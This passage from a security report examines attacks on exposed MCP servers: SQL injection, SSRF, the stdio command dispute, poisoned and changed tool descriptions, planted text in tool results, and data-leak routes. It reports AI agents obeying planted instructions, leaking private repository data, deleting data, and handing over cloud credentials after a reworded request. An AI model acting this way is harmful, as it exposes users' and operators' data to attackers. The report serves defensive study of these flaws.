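The evidence for Padilla's confirmed cases also varies. He showed SQL injection in a document-search server with a hostile search that returned far more text than a normal one. For an SSRF flaw in a server called epwforge, he relied on response time. The server took 11.9 seconds when he told it to fetch the cloud metadata address and 0.3 seconds in the baseline test. He concludes that an attacker could reach cloud credentials. The delay is good evidence that the server tried the address and therefore lacked the check. But a metadata service normally answers in milliseconds, so a wait of nearly 12 seconds looks more like a failed connection than a successful one.

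BlueRock Security found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable to SSRF, according to CloudSEK, while Padilla flagged 7%. Different definitions could explain much of the gap. A tool that fetches any address looks vulnerable in its source code, even if the network where it runs blocks internal addresses.

### The dispute over stdio

The flaws described so far are mistakes in individual servers. In April 2026 the security company OX Security claimed to have found a flaw in the official kits that developers use to build MCP software, but Anthropic denied that it was a flaw.

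To start a stdio server, the host gives the kit a command with its arguments, and the kit runs the command. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the host receives an error, but by then the command has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this "an architectural design decision" that every developer using the kits inherits. OX Security proposed that developers define a list of permitted commands in advance, or set an option acknowledging that their software will run any command.

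Anthropic declined to change the design. Quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software passes commands to Anthropic's kit, also called the behaviour expected. OX Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* that Anthropic considers developers responsible for cleaning the input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio.

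Anthropic is right that the function exists to start programs. The kit cannot distinguish a developer's commands from a stranger's. ARMO, another security company, points out that code editors and package installers have run commands from configuration files for years. Smimite, who audited his own team's MCP server in response, considers the finding narrower than its headline because it concerns MCP clients that accept launch settings from untrusted sources. An outsider cannot change a command that the developer has written into the code. OX Security's totals of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are therefore a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could take over.

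Anthropic's argument about permission works for a code editor on the user's own machine, where the user can approve or refuse a new server, but not for a web application where a stranger can change the settings and the owner never sees a request for approval. OX Security is also right that many teams made the same mistake and that the kits gave them no warning. An option with an alarming name would make the risk hard to overlook, though it would not stop a determined developer.

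The stdio interface does not listen on the network, so a remote attacker can reach it only if another program accepts a command from outside and passes it on. That program is usually a web application that acts as an MCP host and lets its users add servers. An ordinary exposed server that uses HTTP and has a fixed set of tools does not pass on commands in this way.

LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, was one such application. OX Security found that its settings accepted stdio servers and that it issued a session token to anyone who asked, so a stranger could run commands on the machine without logging in. More than 915 copies were visible on the internet. An attacker needed an account to do the same on Letta, an AI agent platform. Letta's settings page offered only web-based connections, but its server still accepted stdio, so OX Security ran commands on Letta's production machines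 by altering a request.

OX Security lists ten affected products. It says attackers could exploit four without logging in and two only after logging in, although one of those two let anyone register. Another product, the code editor Windsurf, received the command through prompt injection, so that attack did need a model.

### What an ordinary firewall rule can catch

Operators can use a WAF while they wait for a patch. Akamai's *How to Prevent Command Injection and SQL Injection Attacks over MCP* shows its WAF detecting an attack on the SQLite server with standard SQL injection rules. This is a single demonstration by the vendor, but the result is plausible because SQL looks much the same in a tool argument as in a web form. The WAF must read the request body to detect it.

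| Flaw | What a WAF rule can match | What needs fixing behind it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | SQL in a field for a name or number | Parameterised queries for values, a list of permitted names |
| Command injection | Shell syntax in a field such as a file location | Programs started without a shell |
| Path traversal | Character sequences that lead out of a folder | A folder check on the final path |
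| SSRF, internal address in the argument | The address itself | A destination check before each fetch |
| SSRF through a redirect or DNS rebinding | Nothing reliable | A destination check at every connection, limits on outgoing traffic |
| Database tool open to strangers | Nothing in the text of the request | A login and a database account with few rights |

Attacks on Google's SSRF flaw are difficult for a WAF to block because the incoming request need not contain an internal address. The address can first appear in another website's reply to the server, which a filter on incoming requests does not inspect. With the Pinot server, a stranger's query can be identical to an analyst's, so a rule that blocks SQL would disable the tool for both. The operator can still configure the WAF to reject requests without a credential, but this is access control and does not depend on recognising an attack.

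Rules work best on fields with a narrow format. If a project number may contain only digits, the WAF can reject everything else without a list of attack patterns. In lanhu-mcp, however, the number is part of a web address inside a tool argument, so the rule has to extract it first. Fields that legitimately contain code are harder to protect. A tool that saves files for programmers will receive SQL and shell commands every day, and a general rule against them will block ordinary work.

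A filter can also approve a command that is more powerful than it looks. To reduce the stdio risk, Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security bypassed these restrictions in one step by using a permitted program that can run other commands. A WAF with the same list of permitted programs would also have let the request through.

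## Prompt injection through an exposed server

Fixing an MCP server's code does not stop prompt injection, because the attack uses text that the server is meant to pass on. Malicious text can reach a language model at five points, and the victim may be someone other than the server's operator.

| Where the text enters | Who writes it | Which model reads it | Whose authority the attacker uses | Victim |
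|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The server's operator, or someone who has taken over the server | The caller's assistant | The user's, across every tool the assistant has | The user |
| Description changed after approval | The same people, at a later date | The caller's assistant | The user's, including the earlier approval | The user |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write to the source that the tool reads | The caller's assistant | The user's | The user, and people whose data the user can see |
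| Prompt template | The server's operator | The caller's assistant | The user's, because the user picked the template | The user |
| Request to a model behind a tool | The caller | The operator's model | The operator's, through the backend credential | The operator, and people whose data the server holds |

Requiring a login keeps strangers away from a model that runs behind a tool, but it does little to protect people whose own assistants connect to the server.

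### Poisoned tool descriptions

Shen, Toyoda and Leung point out in *MCP-38* (2026) that a tool's description and the argument descriptions in its schema are free text that the protocol does not check. A malicious operator can therefore offer a working weather tool and add an instruction to its description, for example to read a private file and pass on the contents. The host puts the descriptions from all connected servers into one context, so the model can carry out the instruction with another server's tools.

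In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often this works. In each test they gave an AI agent an ordinary task and connected it to two MCP servers. A legitimate server offered tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned text. The agent could read a folder that contained a planted secret, and a separate web server recorded every request it received. From 22 to 24 July 2026, the researchers ran 9,720 tests, one for each combination of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools. Eleven of those 12 were frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents.

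The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a result (22.9%), but success covers several outcomes. In 255 tests, the secret reached the researchers' web server, and in another 487 the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. Most of the other successes (1,067) were calls to a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, but Shaikh and Montaruli don't say how many contained the secret. On their figures, an attacker would have obtained it in 2.8% to about 14% of tests.

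The success rate depended far more on the model than on the framework. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit in MCPTox, an earlier benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The newer results don't support a general rule in either direction. The attack succeeded much less often on Anthropic's latest models than on its older ones, but about twice as often on Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) as on Mistral Large 2 (21.6%).

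A low rate does not always mean that a model recognised the attack. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed the same tasks without poisoned text, so a model that is bad at using tools would look resistant. Their scenarios also come from published techniques, which some companies may have used in training. Models can also fail after recognising an attack. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model called the text a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

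None of the frameworks checked the descriptions for hostile text. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three differed for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls specified in the poisoned text. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate at 34.4%. Checking descriptions would help only partly, since the researchers' simple scanner rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios.

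Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft said that an attack on its AutoGen framework would require the attacker to already control the MCP server, and that its documentation describes these servers as trusted. LangChain's maintainers said that their library should pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a company that connects its agents only to servers it runs. It is much weaker for someone who installs a stranger's server from a public registry, which is the situation the researchers tested.

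### Descriptions that change after approval

In a rug pull, a server's operator changes its tool descriptions after a user has reviewed and approved them. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of version pinning in MCP. Because approval is not tied to a particular version of a description, a server that passed an audit can later send different text.

Once the model reads the new text, this is ordinary tool poisoning, and there is no obvious reason it should succeed less often. The attacker's advantage is getting past the review. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared new descriptions with earlier ones, although this would take little effort. A host could store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description when the user approves it and ask for approval again if the hash changes.

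The maintainers of the MCP SDK rejected a report about rug pulls, saying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls" and that a notification the attacker controls is no protection. They are right that nobody should rely on a malicious server to announce its changes, but a host can detect changes by comparing hashes, without the server's help. Review also works only if somebody looks at the calls, and many hosts don't require approval again after the first time.

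Exposure alone does not make a server easier to poison. Shaikh and Montaruli cite Zhou and colleagues' count of servers without a login as a sign that their scenario is realistic, but a missing login normally lets a stranger call the tools, not rewrite their descriptions. To rewrite them, the attacker needs another way in, such as a command injection flaw in the server or control of a lapsed domain name like those OX Security found in registries. Users who approved the original server would then receive the attacker's descriptions from the same address.

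### Outside content in tool results

A legitimate server can also deliver an attack, as with the delivery note in the shop's order record. The attacker can plant text in something the server reads, such as a web page, a support ticket or a chat channel, without having access to the server itself.

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an analyst can find these weaknesses from the tools' descriptions alone. This would help with servers whose code is secret or that are too important to test with live attacks. In the official MCP registry, 3,007 of 18,770 servers (16%) came with neither source code nor a downloadable package.

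The team built MCPSEC, a program that receives only the names, descriptions and argument schemas of a server's tools. A language model, GPT-5.4, first infers where each tool probably gets its data and how that data might reach the reply. Ordinary code assembles these guesses into complete paths and discards malformed ones. The model then assesses whether an outsider can write to each path's source, whether the text would arrive intact, whether the reply can hold free text or only something like a number, and whether the server is likely to filter the text.

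Zhang and colleagues tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. They used controlled test attacks to confirm that 95 were vulnerable. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model in a form that could work as an instruction, whether or not any model obeyed it. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these (98.9%), while a simpler AI agent given the same descriptions had flagged 81 (85.3%).

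The 98.9% recall is less impressive because MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools, while the simpler agent flagged 98. MCPSEC found 13 more confirmed weaknesses but raised 45 more flags. We can't tell how many of the extra flags were false alarms because the team could not safely test every tool. It therefore did not treat unconfirmed tools as safe, and it reports only recall. As a rough indication, the team's source code reviewers judged the predicted attack implausible for 35 of the 143 flagged tools, most often because the tool reduced the outside text to an identifier, a count or a status code.

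MCPSEC is still useful as a first pass and costs an average of $1.65 per server. Most of the simpler agent's misses involved collaboration services. For example, it dismissed a tool for merging pull requests (proposed code changes) because merging looked like a trusted operation. MCPSEC examined the individual fields of the tool's reply and flagged the pull request's title, which an outsider may have written.

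The source code also showed that 132 of the 143 flagged tools (92.3%) did nothing to filter outside text, and only six filtered it effectively. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction on a web page and asked an agent to summarise the page. The agent used a browser tool to run a script that sent stored login data to the researchers' server.

An attacker could use the same method to choose targets. MCPSEC needs only a server's tool list, and most of the exposed servers that Wiz examined gave their full list to strangers.

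Prompt templates are another way for a server's text to enter the conversation. A poisoned template may be more persuasive than a poisoned tool result, since the model could treat it as the user's own request, but this is only a plausible guess. Shaikh and Montaruli list templates as an entry point but did not test them, because none of the frameworks they studied gave access to them.

### How planted text reached a flaw in Anthropic's Git server

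Prompt injection can also trigger a software flaw that the attacker can't reach directly. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes such a case. Git is a program that records changes to a project's files in a folder called a repository, and Anthropic's server lets an AI assistant use Git. The assistant usually starts the server on the developer's machine, where an outsider can't send it requests.

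The security company found three flaws. A developer could limit the server to one repository at startup, but the server never checked the path in each call against that limit. The tool for creating repositories accepted any folder on the machine. The tool for comparing versions of a file passed one argument straight to Git, which could treat it as a command option, including one that overwrites a file, instead of the name of a version.

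The attacker plants instructions in text that a developer's assistant is likely to read, such as a README file, a bug report or a web page. When the developer asks for help with the project, the model reads the planted text along with the request and generates a call to the Git server with a path or argument the attacker chose. The call is correctly formatted, so the server runs it with the developer's permissions. Depending on the flaw, the server then loads private files into the model's context or destroys a file.

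The attacker needs an additional tool to run code. Git can run commands that it finds in a repository's settings, so the attacker needs the assistant to create a repository and then change those settings. Anthropic's Git server can create the repository but can't change its settings. Many assistants can make that change because they can also write files, through another MCP server or the code editor. A reviewer who examines each tool separately may therefore consider its risk manageable and miss the danger of combining them.

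Cyata says the flaws work on any configuration, which is fair for reading and overwriting files, but running code depends on the second tool. Cyata doesn't report how often a model obeyed the planted text, so its findings show what an injected assistant could do but not how likely it was to do it.

These are ordinary software flaws with standard fixes. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects any argument that starts with a hyphen, as Git's options do, and checks that the argument refers to something in the repository. The Hacker News (2026) lists severity scores of 8.1 out of 10 for the argument flaw and 7.1 for the ignored limit, though both score between 6 and 6.5 on the newer version of the scale.

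Cyata submitted the report in June 2025, but Anthropic did not initially accept it. Anthropic reopened the case after Cyata demonstrated file overwriting and code execution in July, accepted the report in September and fixed the flaws in December. The patch limits what a hostile call can do, but it doesn't stop the model from following planted text. An assistant that follows such text can still misuse the repository the developer intended it to access.

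### A language model behind the tool

When a tool passes its input to a language model on the server, anyone who can call the tool can prompt that model. Wiz found exposed servers where the model could also run shell commands. When Wiz's researchers asked one of these agents directly for its cloud credentials, it refused. They then asked it to fetch the same credentials from the cloud metadata service as part of a task presented as a routine maintenance check, and it returned them.

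The callers were anonymous both times, and rewording the request gave them no more right to the credentials. A normal access check would have been based on the caller's identity and produced the same result both times. On this server, the model was the only control on what a caller could do, and its response seems to have depended on the wording of the request. Wiz describes only one exchange, though, and a model may answer the same request differently on another attempt. The case shows that the model's refusal was not a dependable barrier, but not how much the wording contributed to the different result.

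It would also have been hard to notice. The server used its usual credential to make a valid request, so there was no failed login to raise an alarm. Wiz says that the agent's own logs of prompts and actions may be the only useful trace, and many operators don't keep them.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested a similar arrangement on seven models in April 2026. They built a concert website with an AI assistant that could fetch any web address. An administration service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so an outsider could reach it only through the assistant. They deliberately did not check the addresses, so the model was the only obstacle to server-side request forgery. A model behind an MCP tool would be in the same position, although their website was not an MCP server.

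In four scenarios the attacker wrote to the assistant directly, trying to find out which services were running, read user records, delete data, or make a change that produced no visible reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the assistant read them when another customer asked about the event. The researchers ran each scenario ten times per model. They also repeated the planted-review scenario after adding a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions and telling it to refuse all others.

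| Model (successes out of 10) | Find services | Read records | Delete data | Change without reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
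| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About half of the direct attempts succeeded. An operator could not have predicted a model's response to one attack from its response to another. GPT-oss, for example, never disclosed the user records but deleted data every time. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Coder did almost everything a direct attacker asked but never followed the instructions in the planted review, possibly because they give a user's message more weight than text they retrieve. This protects an honest user, but not an operator whose user is the attacker.

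The stricter instructions stopped all the direct attacks on every model. They had mixed results against the planted review, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that they made Llama more vulnerable. But the researchers had also changed the review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had grown, so the new attack text may have caused the rise from 6 to 10. The result does show that a list of permitted addresses in the model's instructions is only text, which other text can override.

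A score such as 10 out of 10 is also weaker evidence than the same score from ten separate conversations would be. The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and may have repeated them. Claude's refusals, for instance, became shorter as the conversation went on.

### When a company procedure is an attack

In the cases above, anyone who saw the planted text would recognise it as hostile. Suppose instead that an employee of the shop asks an assistant to process a large refund according to company procedure. The assistant searches the company's wiki through an MCP server and finds a page with a refund procedure. The procedure requires staff to email the customer's order history to an outside auditor before approving a refund above a certain amount. The page is relevant to the task and reads like every other procedure on the wiki.

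Suppose a page on a shop's wiki tells an AI assistant to email customers' data to an auditor. The assistant should follow the page if the head of finance wrote it and the shop has hired the auditor. But if a stranger added the page through an exposed server that let anyone edit the wiki, and the "auditor" is the stranger's own company, following it gives the data to a thief. The two pages can be identical, including the email address, so a detector that receives only the text must give both the same score and will be wrong about one of them.

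Even if the page came from the company's own wiki, its instructions may not be authorised. A warehouse worker with a genuine login might have written it without any right to set refund policy. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect prompt injections, points out that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction in it. The user's task and the organisation's policy still limit which instructions the model may follow.

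*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, 2026) explains the difficulty using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. The wiki page could mention all five, but it can't prove that the shop hired the auditor or that the customer's data may go there.

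Detection rules differ in how they would treat the refund page. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) looks for text that is unusual for its type of document, addresses the AI agent and gives it instructions. It could miss a forged procedure addressed to staff and flag a genuine company note to AI assistants. The rules in *AgentWatcher* (2026) treat instructions from a source the user named as harmless. The employee asked for the company procedure, so the genuine page and the forgery would both pass.

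*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) includes a prompt with a stricter rule, which tells an agent not to perform actions requested only in a tool's output. This would stop the forged procedure. It could also stop the genuine one, unless the employee's mention of company procedure counts as a request to do whatever the page requires. If it does count, the rule no longer stops the forged procedure.

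To decide correctly, the assistant or its host needs information from outside the page about who wrote the procedure, whether that person may set refund policy, and whether the employer has told the assistant to follow the wiki. OpenAI partly addresses this by ranking instructions according to the authority of their source, such as the developer or the user. But a ranking helps only if the host can identify the true source, and the wiki's search tool may return a page's text without its author.

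Wording can still be good evidence of an attack. For example, an instruction to hide an action from the user rarely has an innocent explanation, and a detector can look for it. But the refund page contains no such wording, and an attacker who has read a few of the company's real procedures doesn't need any.

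## How data leaks from an exposed server

Data leakage is disclosure to someone who has no right to the data, so judging a case requires knowing who received the data and whether they were allowed to have it. For example, whether emailing a customer's order history to the auditor in the shop's refund procedure is a leak depends on whether the auditor is genuine. How confidential the data looks is a poor guide. Showing one customer's address to another is a leak, even if both have logged in. Anyone may see a company's published accounts, so a server that gives them to everyone leaks nothing.

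Data can leak from an MCP server by four routes, and only one of them depends on prompt injection.

| Route | What goes wrong | Who receives the data | Would a login stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | The server uses its backend credential to answer a stranger | Anyone who asks | Yes, if the server also checks what each caller may see |
| Stray secret | A key or password turns up in an error message, a log or a tool result | Anyone who can read that text | Only for people without an account |
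| Mixed-up users | The server sends a reply to the wrong customer | Another legitimate user | No |
| Injected assistant | An assistant reads private data and sends it out through another tool | Whoever planted the instruction, and sometimes the public | No |

### A stranger asks and the server answers

An open request is an ordinary tool call that the server answers for someone with no right to the data. Wiz found a server that gave out a named person's retirement-account balance. Another forwarded searches to a company's internal issue tracker, which held security cases and hardcoded credentials. One search returned 47 critical entries. A third server returned an organisation's entire record of security flaws in its software, which an attacker could use to plan a break-in. The record listed flaws by file and line and included findings that staff had dismissed as false alarms.

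*Shared Context* (Pollock, 2026) describes a larger case, which Pollock and his colleagues at a security company discovered on Friday 20 March 2026. A private equity firm with about $4 billion under management had connected an MCP server to its account at Snowflake, a cloud database service. Anyone on the internet could read 8,385 tables. The tables included 21,620 current contacts, details of planned deals, the contents of employees' emails, and keys for services such as the firm's Amazon cloud account. Pollock's team warned the firm that day. The data was still open on Monday, so the team wrote to two employees at their personal addresses, and it became inaccessible later that day. According to Pollock, the firm never replied or disclosed the incident.

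Pollock gives the names and sizes of many of the tables, which makes this the best-documented open request in an operating business. But he doesn't name the firm, so outsiders can't check his account. He suggests that the tables held every key the firm used, but he is guessing from the length of the list.

He also argues that MCP servers are more dangerous than accidentally exposed cloud storage. A storage service has its own privacy settings, which staff can learn to use, but an MCP server can bypass the protections of the systems behind it, including a database with no public address. The same is true of any web application that holds a database password.

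Requests to an open server are hard to notice because they are valid and no login fails, as with the agent that gave cloud credentials to Wiz. The database logs the MCP server's account, not the person who called the server.

The MCP server, or a proxy in front of it, may record the caller's network address, but without a login the operator can't match that address to a person and check what they were entitled to see. An employee's assistant and a stranger's script may both call from a cloud company's addresses. Copying millions of rows could stand out by volume, but a lookup of one retirement balance will not. At the private equity firm, Snowflake's records would presumably show the researchers' queries and those of the firm's own AI tools under the same account.

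### Secrets in logs and tool results

Even a caller who is allowed to use a tool may not be allowed to see everything it returns. Wiz called a tool that retrieves the logs of small programs running in Amazon's cloud. The logs contained the programs' environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts), including API keys. On another server, a tool result included a connection string, which contains a database's address and password. An error message can leak the same string if the server fails to connect to the database and returns the details of the attempt.

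Wiz found these secrets on servers open to strangers, but requiring a login would not have removed them. A colleague who logged in only to find out why a program had crashed would have received the same keys. An MCP server can also write secrets to logs itself. According to PolicyLayer, the MCP server app from Splunk, which makes software for collecting and searching logs, wrote session and authorization tokens to an internal log in clear text. Any user with access to that log could read other sessions' active credentials.

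A leaked key can do more damage than a leaked record. Its holder may be able to connect to the service without going through the MCP server or any firewall in front of it. The key works until somebody cancels it, so taking the server offline doesn't end the leak. If anyone copied the private equity firm's keys before 23 March, they would have kept their access until the firm replaced the keys.

### One customer receives another's data

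Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could expose one organisation's data to MCP users at other organisations, and it took the server offline, according to UpGuard (2025). The data included tasks, comments and uploaded files. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) adds that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually after the service returned on 17 June.

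Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. But Asana notified every organisation with a user who had tried the MCP server, so the estimate is probably the number of customers at risk. UpGuard reports no indication that attackers exploited the bug or that anyone viewed another customer's data. Asana did ask customers to look for data that wasn't theirs and delete it, so it had not ruled this out. The bug existed for a month, but nobody has shown that data reached the wrong people throughout that time, or at all. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that the platform "was leaking data for a month".

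Asana promised a technical explanation only on request. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), published in February, describes a flaw in the official TypeScript kit for writing MCP servers that can cause such a mix-up.

Every MCP request carries a number, which the client uses to match the reply to the request. The kit's standard client counts up from 0, so many clients use the same numbers. This is harmless if the server keeps their connections apart, but some servers reused a single transport (the part of the program that receives requests and returns replies) for several clients. The transport kept one list for all of them, recording which connection each request number belonged to.

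Suppose Anna's assistant sends the shop's server request number 2, asking about her order. Before the server replies, Ben's assistant sends its own request number 2. Ben's entry replaces Anna's in the list, and the server sends Anna's order to Ben. This can happen even when both customers have logged in correctly, and it involves no attack or language model error.

The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the kit, but only on servers that reused a transport while two or more clients were active. A related error, in which several connections shared one server object, could misdirect progress messages and some final replies. Since version 1.26.0, the kit stops with an error if a developer makes either mistake. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warned in April that mcp-handler, another package for building servers, had accepted the older versions of the kit. Clients of mcp-handler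 servers could share login information as well as tool results. GitHub's advisory names no server that actually mixed up its clients' data.

### An assistant carries the data out

On 26 May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* how an assistant could leak private data through GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The demonstration involved a user with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report an issue on a public repository, so the attacker posted an issue containing instructions for an AI agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues.

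The model read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. GitHub's server worked as designed. The assistant acted with the user's permissions, which allowed it to read the private repositories and publish in the public one. Claude Desktop, the host application, asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

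Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on accounts set up for the purpose and doesn't report how often it worked. The company sells a product it recommends as a remedy.

GitHub has since made three relevant changes. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained a recognisable secret, such as an access key. GitHub acknowledged that this "won't stop non-secret data leaks", so the scan would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack from publishing a salary or a plan to emigrate.

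In December, GitHub (2025) turned on a filter that removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and other text that a human reader would not see. The filter stops attackers from hiding instructions in such text, but visible instructions still get through.

The third change, an optional lockdown mode, comes closest to blocking the attack. With it on, the server withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories if their author lacks push access, the right to change the repository's code. This would keep an outsider's planted issue from reaching the model, but it would also withhold outsiders' honest bug reports, so a user who asked for the open issues, as in the demonstration, could get an incomplete list. GitHub says it is reasonable to turn lockdown mode off for jobs such as sorting issues and detecting spam, provided that other safety controls are in place.

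Aikido reports that mistakes in lockdown mode's authorization checks, which GitHub fixed in version 1.0.3, could let malicious users get past the filter. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes a later flaw on servers with several users. The server ran its lockdown checks with the first user's credentials for every user, so it could misjudge which content to trust. If the first user's token expired, the protection failed completely. GitHub fixed this flaw in version 1.1.2, in June 2026.

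Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem through its server alone. Lockdown mode shows that a server can block this particular attack, but with a trade-off. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an assistant to one repository per session. This would have prevented the leak even after the model followed the attacker's instructions, but it rules out legitimate work across repositories. It also wouldn't stop an assistant from sending the data out through a different MCP server.

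### The lethal trifecta

Three weeks after the GitHub demonstration, the software developer Simon Willison used it as an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argues that an assistant is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker's text in the untrusted content tells the model to collect the private data and send it. If any of the three is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the model or no way to receive the data.

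The argument depends on models following instructions in what they read, whoever wrote them. Willison thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a planted command. That no longer holds for every model, since some in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests almost never obeyed one.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the stronger claim that none of 720 attacks, covering 72 scenarios, succeeded against the newest models in Claude Code, its coding assistant, with a setting called auto mode. A company Anthropic had hired carried out the attacks. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* welcomes the result but asks for independent confirmation. His caution is reasonable because, even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be statistically compatible with about 4% of all scenarios working, and an attacker who can make many attempts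 needs only one to work.

Each of the three conditions is easier to meet than it looks. Private data, for example, can come from an assistant's memory of earlier conversations as well as from a company database. In July 2026 Willison described an attack in which Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from what Claude's ordinary chat service remembered.

Untrusted content can arrive through any channel that accepts text from outsiders, including email. Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server in which the attacker filed a support ticket containing malicious instructions. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool followed those instructions with the employee's permissions and copied internal data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

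A route for data to leave is the hardest condition to rule out, because it may not look like a communication channel. In the Atlassian case it was a reply to a customer, and in the GitHub case it was a pull request. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes another route in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic had published as an example and no longer maintains. Slack, like many chat programs, automatically opens links to show a preview. If an assistant posts a link with private data in its address, the preview sends that data to whoever runs the linked site, even if nobody clicks.

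Willison recommends removing at least one of the three conditions, usually the ability to send data out, because assistants lose less usefulness that way. With MCP, it may be unclear who should do this. A user can connect one server that reads private files, another that reads web pages and a third that sends messages. Each operator sees a harmless service, and only the user's host combines all three capabilities.

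Asking the user to approve every action is a weak safeguard. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid participants, described by Willison, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through their work. The participants were using a coding assistant and, as far as we know, had none of their own private data at stake, so the rate may differ in other settings.

The trifecta explains leaks through an injected assistant, but a server can also leak without meeting its conditions. The private equity firm's data was open to anyone who sent a query, with no untrusted content or model involved. Splunk's tokens were readable in a log, and the flaw in the TypeScript kit could send data to the wrong customer without an attacker. A server could therefore still leak by these three routes even if its operator removed all untrusted content from the assistant's reach.

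Blocking outgoing traffic also has less effect if a model runs behind a tool on an exposed server, because the caller who writes the untrusted text also receives the server's reply, which can contain the leaked data. Wiz asked one such agent to perform "routine maintenance" and received cloud credentials in the reply.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

None of these cases is a known theft. Researchers obtained real data they had no right to from the private equity firm and from the servers that Wiz tested, and they reported what they found. Nobody has said whether anyone else accessed that data before them. Asana's bug was in a live service, but there is no sign that anyone exploited it. The GitHub and Atlassian attacks were staged.

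Willison said of prompt injection in *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". His remark is now a year old, and it doesn't cover requests to an open server, which need no injection. It is also hard to know how much a lack of reported thefts means, because a thief who used an open server would have left few traces, and the private equity firm's customers would not have learned of the exposure from the firm.

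UpGuard lists a February 2026 campaign in which the operators of SmartLoader, a malware program, cloned an MCP server for the Oura ring, a health tracker. The campaign is evidence that criminals are interested in people who install MCP software, but because the server was counterfeit, it is not evidence of theft from a server that a legitimate operator had left open.

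## How an AI firewall scores prompt injection

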